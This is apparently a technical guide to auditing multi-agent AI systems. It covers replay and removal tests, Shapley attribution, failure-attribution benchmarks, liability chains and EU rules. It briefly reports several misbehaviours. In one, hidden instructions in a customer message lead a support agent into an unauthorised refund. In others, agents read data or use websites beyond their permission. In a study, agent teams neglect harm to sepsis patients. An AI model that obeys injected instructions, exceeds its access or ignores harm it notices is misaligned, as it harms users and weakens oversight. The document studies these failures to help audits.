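Replays save the auditor from rerunning the whole task. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) notes that full reruns are resource-intensive and hard to interpret, because later steps may turn out differently for reasons unrelated to the change. It therefore keeps the earlier steps fixed and changes only the information available to the model at one decision. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a tool that can change a chosen step by rerunning the model's decision, forcing a different action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history or swapping the model.

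After the change, the agents have to continue the task while the auditor observes what they do. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns later steps where a program can execute them and otherwise predicts their results. These predictions may be a reasonable guide to what to test next, but they don't count as removal tests.

Even an unchanged replay may not match the original run. Shah notes that models hosted by a provider can give different answers to the same input, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. A local model can reproduce a run exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed. Shah's tool also leaves out real tools with side effects. An auditor who replays a step that sends an email needs a stand-in for the email service, or the replay will send the email again.

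Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a problem that is easier to miss. They saved 24 states from an agent benchmark in which tools failed at random, and used a fixed program in place of a language model. Five copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The saved states did not include the current position in the random number sequence that decided which calls failed. When they restored that position too, all the differences disappeared.

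Before removing anything, the auditor should replay the run unchanged and compare each step with the original trace. An auditor who had compared the copies only with one another would have wrongly concluded that the replay was exact. Comparing only final outcomes would also have missed the differences, since the outcomes were the same in every condition.

### When a backup hides the dependence

Suppose the auditor tests R and S in a sandboxed copy, removing R by deleting its file, and gets these (invented) results:

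| Rates agents present | Success rate of the cash report |
|---|---|
| R and S | 94% |
| S only | 93% |
| R only | 94% |
| Neither | 8% |

Removing R alone causes a 1-point drop and removing S alone causes none, but removing both causes an 86-point drop. An auditor who tested one agent at a time would conclude that neither matters. If the company then shut both down, the report would fail on most mornings.

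Philosophers have long studied this problem. David Lewis proposed in 1973 that a cause is, roughly, an event without which the effect would not have happened. The standard difficulty for this account involves two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw plainly caused the bottle to break, even though the bottle would have broken without it.

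One response is to disable the backup and then check whether removing the agent makes a difference. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed this idea into a formal definition. With S switched off, removing R lowers the success rate from 94% to 8%, so R passes the test. S also passes, because removing it while R is off lowers the success rate from 93% to 8%. The test shows that each agent can be decisive, but not which one supplied the rates on a given morning. For that the auditor needs the trace, which would show that D's software read R's file and never called S.

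A substitution can reveal R's influence without changing S. In a replay, the auditor changes one rate in R's file to a plausible but wrong number. The software finds no error, so S does not intervene, and the cash total changes.

### Dividing the effect between R and S

The auditor may also want to divide the 86 points between the two agents. The usual method is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 and which *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes as the unique fair division rule in cooperative games. The auditor imagines the agents joining one at a time, notes how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. With two agents there are only two orders:

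| Order of arrival | R adds | S adds |
|---|---|---|
| R, then S | 94 − 8 = 86 | 94 − 94 = 0 |
| S, then R | 94 − 93 = 1 | 93 − 8 = 85 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 43.5 | 42.5 |

The shares add up to the full 86 points, so the method captures the effect that the one-at-a-time test missed. But losing R would cause a drop of 1 point if S still worked and 86 points if S did not, so R's share of 43.5 points does not predict the drop in either case.

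The shares also don't distinguish an either-or dependence from a joint one. Suppose D needed both agents and succeeded only 8% of the time with either one alone. The first agent included would contribute nothing and the second 86 points, so each agent's share, averaged over both orders, would be 43. These shares are almost identical to those in the table, but losing one agent would now stop the report. The auditor should therefore publish the four success rates alongside the shares. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor can add the rates with both agents and with neither, then subtract the two rates with one agent. This gives 94 + 8 − 94 − 93 = −85 for the either-or dependence and 94 + 8 − 8 − 8 = +86 for the joint one. A large negative number means that the agents can replace each other, and a large positive number means that the task needs both.

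The number of combinations doubles with each agent. Testing all six agents in the cash report would take 64 combinations, or 6,400 runs at 100 runs each. For steps in a run, Shah reduces the work by sampling random orders instead of trying them all. In a simulated failure that happened only if two specific steps out of three both went wrong, the estimated shares were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, adding up to 0.909 against a true total of 0.91. The cash report has the same structure, since it usually fails only if R and S are both missing.

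*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) estimates each agent's share from a single run. This takes much less compute than rerunning the system, but the method works from a graph of what the agents did in that run, so a backup that stayed idle would presumably get no share. That makes the method a poor choice for finding S.

The auditor can use the map to decide which agents to remove together, starting with those labeled either-or. The runs without R may reveal a backup that is missing from the map. Whenever removing an agent makes no difference, the auditor should read the trace to see whether another agent took over.

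### How many runs are enough

R's 1-point effect may be nothing more than chance. With 100 separate runs in each condition, the 95% interval around the difference between 94% and 93% is

±1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 100 + 0.93 × 0.07 / 100) ≈ ±0.07, or 7 points.

The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 6-point gain without R to an 8-point loss. The 86-point effect has almost the same margin, so its plausible range is about 79 to 93 points, well above zero. The Shapley shares are each uncertain by about 5 points, so the auditor cannot tell whether R or S contributes more.

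An auditor would need roughly 9,500 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point. Few auditors need that much precision. It is usually enough to know that losing R would lower performance by no more than about 8 points while S works.

Using the same mornings in both conditions makes the comparison more precise, because easy and hard mornings then affect both conditions equally. If the report succeeded only with R on two mornings, only without R on one, and had the same result in both conditions on the other 97, the margin of error would shrink to about 3.4 points, but the interval would still include zero.

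Testing many links can also produce false positives. Among twenty links that make no difference, about one will appear to matter at the 95% level by chance. The auditor should repeat any surprising result with new runs before adding it to the map.

### Testing the cause of a single failure

After a failure, the auditor needs to find out what made that run go wrong, a task researchers call failure attribution. Under a common definition, also used in *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), an error is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to adjust. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts as the decisive one. Researchers call the agent that made this error "responsible", meaning that it caused the failure, not that it is to blame.

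The decision that leads to damage often comes before the step that does the damage. In Shah's example, a customer's message to a support agent contains hidden instructions to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund only carried out the earlier decision. Shah therefore reruns the agent's decision at each step many times and looks for the last step where a new decision still changes the outcome. Rerunning an earlier step also gives the agent another chance at every later decision, which can make the earlier step appear to matter.

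An agent may also succeed on a second attempt by chance. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) control for this by using the agent's original action as a placebo. They restore a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, replace the agent's action and let the same agent continue five times. They then do the same with the original action and subtract its success rate from the replacement's.

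To apply this to a wrong cash report, the auditor could restore the run to just before D's software reads the rates, then continue it 20 times with a corrected file and 20 times with the original file as a placebo. If 18 runs succeed with the corrected file and 2 with the original, the correction raises the success rate from 10% to 90%, a gain of 80 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the file caused the failure. Without the placebo runs, the auditor would have overstated the effect by 10 points.

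Canale and Soulis used the method to test how well 13 models could diagnose 62 persistent failures in a simulated online shop. Each model read the whole failed run and proposed one replacement action. The best model's proposals raised the success rate by 51.3 points, although no difference between any two models was statistically reliable. For five of the failures, no model's proposal worked. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures but the weakest of five models at preventing them by supervising runs as they happened.

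A successful repair does not always identify the original cause, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. If R's file is wrong, the auditor could repair the report either by correcting the file or by making D look up the correct rate elsewhere. Only the first also prevents the error for other agents that read the file.

### How well models can find the cause by reading

Rerunning failures takes a lot of compute, so many researchers ask a language model to read the trace and name the agent and step at fault. This work starts from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs, 126 from automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 from a hand-built system. People labelled the agent and step at fault in each run. The best method at the time named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

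Several methods from 2026 do much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to turn the trace into a graph of which outputs later steps reused, and another to follow the error backwards through the graph. BLADE (Guo and colleagues) checks whether each agent correctly used the information it received. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model together with the software that runs it.

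| Method | Automatic teams: agent | Automatic teams: step | Hand-built system: agent | Hand-built system: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakish and colleagues | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Su and colleagues | 62.2% | 44.7% | 68.4% | 29.3% |

Part of the improvement comes from better models. Bakish and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5 named the right step for 46.4% of the automatic teams' failures by reading only the raw log. The right step is still found in fewer than a third of the hand-built system's failures, where the difference between 31.0% and 29.3% is one run out of 58. *CoLFA* (November 2026) reports step accuracy 1.84% to 3.26% above the best earlier method in each of its tests, while using 66% to 90% less text.

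BLADE's results support checking how each agent used its source, not only whose output it used. In one failed run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. A map of who used whose output would lead an auditor back to the program, which had made no error. Giving the model such a map helped on some sets of runs and not on others. Adding a check of how each agent used its source improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four sets that Guo and colleagues examined.

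Higher scores on other benchmarks warrant more caution. BLADE found the right step in 80.9% of one set of runs from *Who&When Pro*, a collection of 12,326 failures that researchers made by replaying successful runs and inserting an error into each. Inserted errors can be unusually easy to spot. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step's reasoning separately, so it could not compare steps. It still found 95% to 100% of the errors in two of the collection's systems. Models trained on one system's labels scored almost perfectly, then lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error.

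Labels for natural failures can also follow patterns. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer service agents and found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had given up, and the labels marked the step where they stopped as the failure. Replays could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and for those, naming the last step did little better than chance. An auditor who insists on finding one decisive step may be looking for something that does not exist. Even where it does, people can reasonably disagree about which step caused a failure, because they make different assumptions about how the agents should have done the task (*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

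More complete records make it easier to find the agent and step that caused a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected records of 220 failures that included each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. With the full record, the best reading method identified the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. With outputs alone, the figures were 54% and 17%. Rerunning the system from the suspected steps raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

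All these methods can identify only steps that are in the record. If R changes its file and the record contains only messages between P, D and W, a model can at best name D, where the wrong figures first appear. The auditor should add file writes and service calls to the record before asking for a diagnosis, and can then use the model's answer as a suggestion for which step to rerun first.

### When a test gives the wrong answer

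A substitute may differ from the original agent in ways unrelated to the role. Suppose the auditor replaces W with a more capable model that writes dates in another format, and P's checking script rejects the report. The success rate falls because of the date format, not because W writes better. As a check, the auditor can also replace W with a fresh copy of itself. If that lowers the success rate too, the cause is something lost in the swap, such as W's stored notes. The auditor can also try two or three different substitutes, since they are unlikely to share the same quirk.

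Agents may also adapt when another agent is removed. With R and S both gone, D might search the web for exchange rates and produce a correct report. Judged by success rate alone, D would appear to need neither agent, although nobody had approved the website it used. The auditor should therefore check how the agents succeeded as well as how often. Adapting can take time, so the first few runs after a removal may go worse than later ones.

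Whether the auditor should let the other agents adapt depends on the question. To estimate what the company would lose if R shut down, the auditor should let them respond freely. To measure what R contributed to a past run, it makes more sense to hold them to their recorded actions wherever possible.

Some tasks run too rarely to provide many test cases. Replaying the last three year-end reports, for example, provides only three different cases, however many times the auditor runs each one. Even if a task succeeds in all 30 test runs with an agent removed, the true failure rate without that agent could still be as high as about 10%.

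Testing other tasks directly would do too much harm. For example, an auditor should not remove the agent that checks for fraud from a live payment system, because real fraud could go through. The auditor can instead replay past payments without that agent, using a stand-in for the bank, stop each run before any money moves, and count how many known frauds would have gone through. That count leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and any new ones that criminals would attempt once the check was gone. If a replay is impossible, the auditor should keep the link on the map, mark it as untested, and include the code or permissions that suggest it exists.

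## Assigning responsibility and reporting the findings

A removal test can show that the cash report is wrong when R's file is wrong, but it can't show that R did anything it shouldn't have. A company that has to correct the report, pay for the damage or change the system needs to know more than which agent caused the failure.

### Four questions about one failure

Suppose R adds a column to its exchange-rate file at 06:00. D's software then reads yesterday's rates, and the report overstates the company's cash. A manager relies on the report to approve a payment that overdraws an account, and the bank charges the company €5,000.

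For each party, the auditor should ask whether it caused the error, whether it had committed to preventing it, whether it had permission for what it did, and whether it is answerable for the result. Whoever is answerable has to explain what happened, put things right and bear any losses.

| Party | Caused the error? | Committed to preventing it? | Had permission? | Answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
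| R | Yes, by changing the file | No | Yes, it maintains the file | No |
| D | Yes, by using the rates unchecked | Only if it promised correct figures | Yes | Only through its operator |
| P | In part, by passing the figures on | Yes, if the report it agreed to produce had to be correct | Yes | Only through its operator |
| Finance systems team, which runs D | Yes, if it left out a check on the file | Depends on its duties within the company | Yes | Yes |

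The report would have been right without R's change, so R is a cause in the ordinary sense. But R had no duty to D and no record that D read the file. An auditor who names only R as the root cause encourages the company to restrict an agent that broke no rule, while D's software continues to accept any file it finds in the folder.

The answers can also differ in other ways. When B read the dollar balances without permission, it exceeded its authority but caused no error in the report. P may have broken a commitment to the user even though its own work was faultless.

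No agent is answerable in its own right. D can supply a log, which may provide most of the explanation, but it can't pay the bank's €5,000.

### Why answerability thins out along a chain

Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability should follow the chain of agreements, so that each party answers for its subcontractors' mistakes. If B's mistake costs the user money, the user can claim against whoever is responsible for P, who can claim against whoever is responsible for D, who can claim against whoever is responsible for B. Checking follows the same chain. D checks B's work and sends P a signed statement that it has done so, and P checks both D's own work and that statement.

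Each handover needs an agreement and a record that survives. If each handover has a 90% chance of leaving a usable record, a chain of five handovers has a 59% chance of leaving a complete set of records. Where different firms run the agents, the firm just before a missing agreement or record may have to bear a loss that someone further down the chain caused. In the cash report, D's operator could not pass the claims on even with perfect records, because D has no agreement with R.

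Tomašev and colleagues warn that long delegation chains can also create an "accountability vacuum", because it may be neither feasible nor reasonable to expect a user to audit an agent many handovers away.

### Accepting liability or stopping to ask

Their remedy is the "liability firebreak", a point set in advance at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, without passing it on, or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. If the company put a firebreak between D and B, D would have to answer to the user for all of B's work or get the user's approval before bringing in B.

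The first option is useful only if a person or firm with money has agreed to it. A message in which D accepts liability binds nobody unless D's operator gave D the authority to do so. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest insurance, and deposits that a delegatee forfeits if its work fails. The deposit has to match the possible loss, and €300 would cover only 6% of a €5,000 bank charge.

Stopping for approval takes time. The user asks for the cash report at 07:45 and needs it by 09:00, so if each approval takes ten minutes, seven of them use up 70 of the 75 minutes. Tomašev and colleagues also expect overseers who receive too many requests to start approving them without proper checks. They warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", where a person has no real control over the outcome and is there mainly to absorb the blame. A finance user who gets a request at 08:20 to let B read euro balances,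 with no explanation of why D needs B, is close to that position.

Firebreaks are therefore best kept for actions that are hard to undo, where Tomašev and colleagues also want them to be strictest. The cash report probably needs no firebreak between P and D, but it would need one before any agent moved money or sent account data outside the company.

A firebreak doesn't cover R, because D never delegates a task to R and so never has to make the choice a firebreak requires. To fix this, the company can make D's operator responsible for everything D's figures depend on, including files and services, as well as for the agents D delegates to.

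### Dividing responsibility into shares

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) divides responsibility among the agents by formula. Each handover has a delegation degree α between 0 and 1, the fraction of decision-making authority that passes to the next agent. An agent's share of responsibility is the authority that reached it multiplied by the fraction it kept. The last agent keeps everything that reached it.

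Suppose P passes 80% of the authority over the figures to D, and D passes half of what it received to B:

- D's share is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4
- B's share is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

Sun states that the shares add up to 1, but here they add up to 0.8. The formula leaves out P, the agent at the top of the chain, which kept the other 0.2 of the authority. An auditor who uses the formula should add P's share.

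A larger problem arises when agents delegate fully. If both degrees are 1, B's share is 1 and D's is 0, whereas under the rule of Tomašev and colleagues D's side would still answer to P for everything. Their rule is better for deciding who must put things right because, like the rule that keeps the first debtor responsible, it gives D a reason to check on B. Sun's shares are better for describing who had room to decide, but calculating them requires a number that no ordinary log contains, and the first version of Sun's paper has no experimental results.

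Research on human organisations is another reason to assign D some share of the responsibility. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, draws on it to argue that delegation redistributes responsibility without removing it. The delegatee gets limited discretion, while the delegator keeps supervising and can take the task back.

Mateescu sets five conditions for legitimate delegation to AI agents. The user must have authorised it, its scope must be limited, the user must be able to follow what the agents did and why, the user must be able to interrupt or refuse, and people must keep the practical skills needed to supervise. An auditor can use these conditions to test whether the person named as responsible can account for what the agents did. The fifth condition is easy to overlook, but a finance user who has not prepared a cash report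 by hand for two years may no longer notice when the total looks wrong.

### When each agent leaves the problem to another

Agents can also become less answerable for a task while the work is still going on. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied why teams of agents made less safe choices than a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

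The agents could not meet both the safety target and the cost target, so they had to choose between them. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating the 27 needed to meet the safety target at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, which is over the cost target.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Claude models in two arrangements, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement. In one arrangement, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager agent split it among eight coding agents that could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet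 4.6.

Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these three things less often than single agents. Averaged over the five models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, and it shrank to 4 after controlling for these behaviours. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the job even when they saw a problem they would have dealt with if working alone. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

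In a second task, agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to trade off readership against misinformation. The table gives the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
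| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coding agents. It was responsible for the safety of the whole system and was allowed to change any file. Combining the lead with the specification was the most reliable remedy. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably close it either.

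The evidence that the remedy works is stronger than the evidence for why it works. Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned the arrangements but only observed the testing and fixing, so those behaviours may not have caused the whole difference. In the news task, testing and fixing accounted for 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. The study also used models from only one company.

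The cash report has the same weakness as these teams. D checks its query and W checks its text, but no agent is assigned to check whether the total is plausible. An auditor could recommend assigning that check to a lead agent. Letting the lead change any file would conflict with the rule that each agent should have only the access it needs, so it might instead get read access and the power to hold the report back. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead with these narrower permissions. A person would still need to be accountable for the lead's work, because assigning the check to an agent makes the error more likely to be caught but does not make anyone answerable for missing it.

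### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act places its duties on people and organisations, mainly the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that when an agent runs on another company's model, the model's provider has duties separate from those of the agent's provider.

The Act's detailed rules on logs and oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people are creditworthy. A system that prepares an internal cash report is unlikely to count.

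| Subject | Main requirements for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Logs | The system must record events automatically (Article 12). Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). |
| Oversight | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system (Article 14). The deployer must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26). |
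| Suppliers | The provider and any firm that supplies components or tools must agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs (Article 25). |

These requirements are not yet in force. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The same amendment made breaches of the rule on supplier agreements punishable by fines. Systems on the market before those dates generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. In December 2026, an auditor can recommend preparing for these rules but cannot report a breach of them.

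A company can become a provider without intending to. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this can happen when the company changes the purpose of an existing system in a way that makes the system high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) gives the example of creating an agent to sift CVs, and adds that keeping a human involved does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and it is preparing separate ones on how responsibility is divided along the supply chain.

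Splitting a high-risk job among several agents does not avoid the rules either. As the law firm Freshfields explains, the draft treats agents that coordinate through linked actions as one system. It exempts only separable parts that do purely procedural or preparatory work and contribute nothing to the high-risk purpose. A dependence map would help identify those parts, because a supplier like R may look separate on an organisation chart even though the result depends on its file. *AI Agents Under EU Law* likewise says the provider's first task is to inventory the agent's actions, data flows and connected systems.

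Official guidance elsewhere is largely voluntary, and neither of the following documents creates a legal duty. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI, asking organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance and to keep people meaningfully accountable. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how to identify and authorise software agents.

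### A form for findings

Each finding should describe one link, so that someone can act on it without reading the whole audit. The entries below cover two links in the cash report from a morning when D started work without confirming P's request.

| Field | D to R | P to D |
|---|---|---|
| Link | D's software reads exchange rates from R's file | P gets the week's figures from D |
| Type of dependence | Either-or: R or S is enough | Single supplier: P may read the balances but has no connection to the database |
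| Who is aware of it | Neither agent | Both, though they may understand "the figures" differently |
| Handover | None | Request without confirmed acceptance, open |
| Commitment | None | None confirmed, and no standing rule |
| Authority | D's software has standing access to the folder | Token for the user with D as actor: read all balances until 09:00 |
| Evidence and its strength | Strong: the code, plus removal tests on 100 past mornings | Moderate: P's request and list of tools, but no removal test |
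| Effect if the link fails | File missing: S takes over, and success falls from 94% to 93%. File wrong or out of date: S may not take over, and the total may be wrong. S missing too: success falls to 8%. | No figures, so no report by 09:00 |
| Remedy | The finance systems team makes D's software check the file's date and layout, and switch to S if either is wrong. The company requires a week's notice of layout changes. | D confirms each request by restating the accounts, date and deadline. P's operator sets a time after which P alerts the user. |

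A link is rated "strong" if a test has confirmed it, "moderate" if code, settings or records support it, and "weak" if it rests only on what agents say. Where sources conflict, the entry should give both accounts. "None" is a finding and should be written out rather than left blank, because a reader can't tell whether a blank means "none" or that nobody asked the question.

The remedy specifies who must act, and for D's link to R, that party is not R. A new notice rule would require R's operator to give notice of future changes, but it would not make R's earlier change a breach.

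### Choosing which links to check

A company with hundreds of agents may have thousands of links, too many to run removal tests on all of them. Some should always be checked. Tomašev and colleagues argue for "safety floors", which are checks on tasks such as financial transactions and the handling of health data that agents cannot skip to save time or money.

For the rest, the auditor can rank links by a rough estimate of each one's yearly loss, which is the chance of a failure multiplied by the chance that nobody notices it in time and by the cost if nobody does. The figures here are invented.

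| Link | Chance of failure in a year | Chance nobody notices in time | Cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A payments agent relies on an approvals agent | 1% | 50% | €2,000,000 | €10,000 |
| D reads R's file | 10% | 80% | €50,000 | €4,000 |
| P gets figures from D | 20% | 5% | €50,000 | €500 |
| P gets text from W | 30% | 50% | €500 | €75 |

P's link to D fails twice as often as D's link to R but ranks much lower, because P notices at once when no figures arrive. The inputs are guesses, so the auditor should not rely on small differences. But W would still rank far below R even if the estimate for W were ten times too low.

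A supplier shared by several agents needs a combined estimate of expected loss. If twelve agents read R's file with similar consequences, the expected loss is about €48,000, which puts the file at the top of the list. One check of the file's date and layout could protect all twelve agents.

A ranking can include only links already on the map. To look for missing links, the auditor should also pick finished results at random and trace each back through every file, service and agent behind it, reading the code for fallbacks that did not run. If 60 such results turn up no missing links, up to about 5% of all results could still have one.

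Signed statements can save the auditor work further down a chain. If D has signed that it checked B's figures on 200 mornings, the auditor can repeat 20 of those checks, chosen at random. If D did any of the 20 incorrectly or not at all, the auditor should stop relying on D's signature and look at B's work directly.
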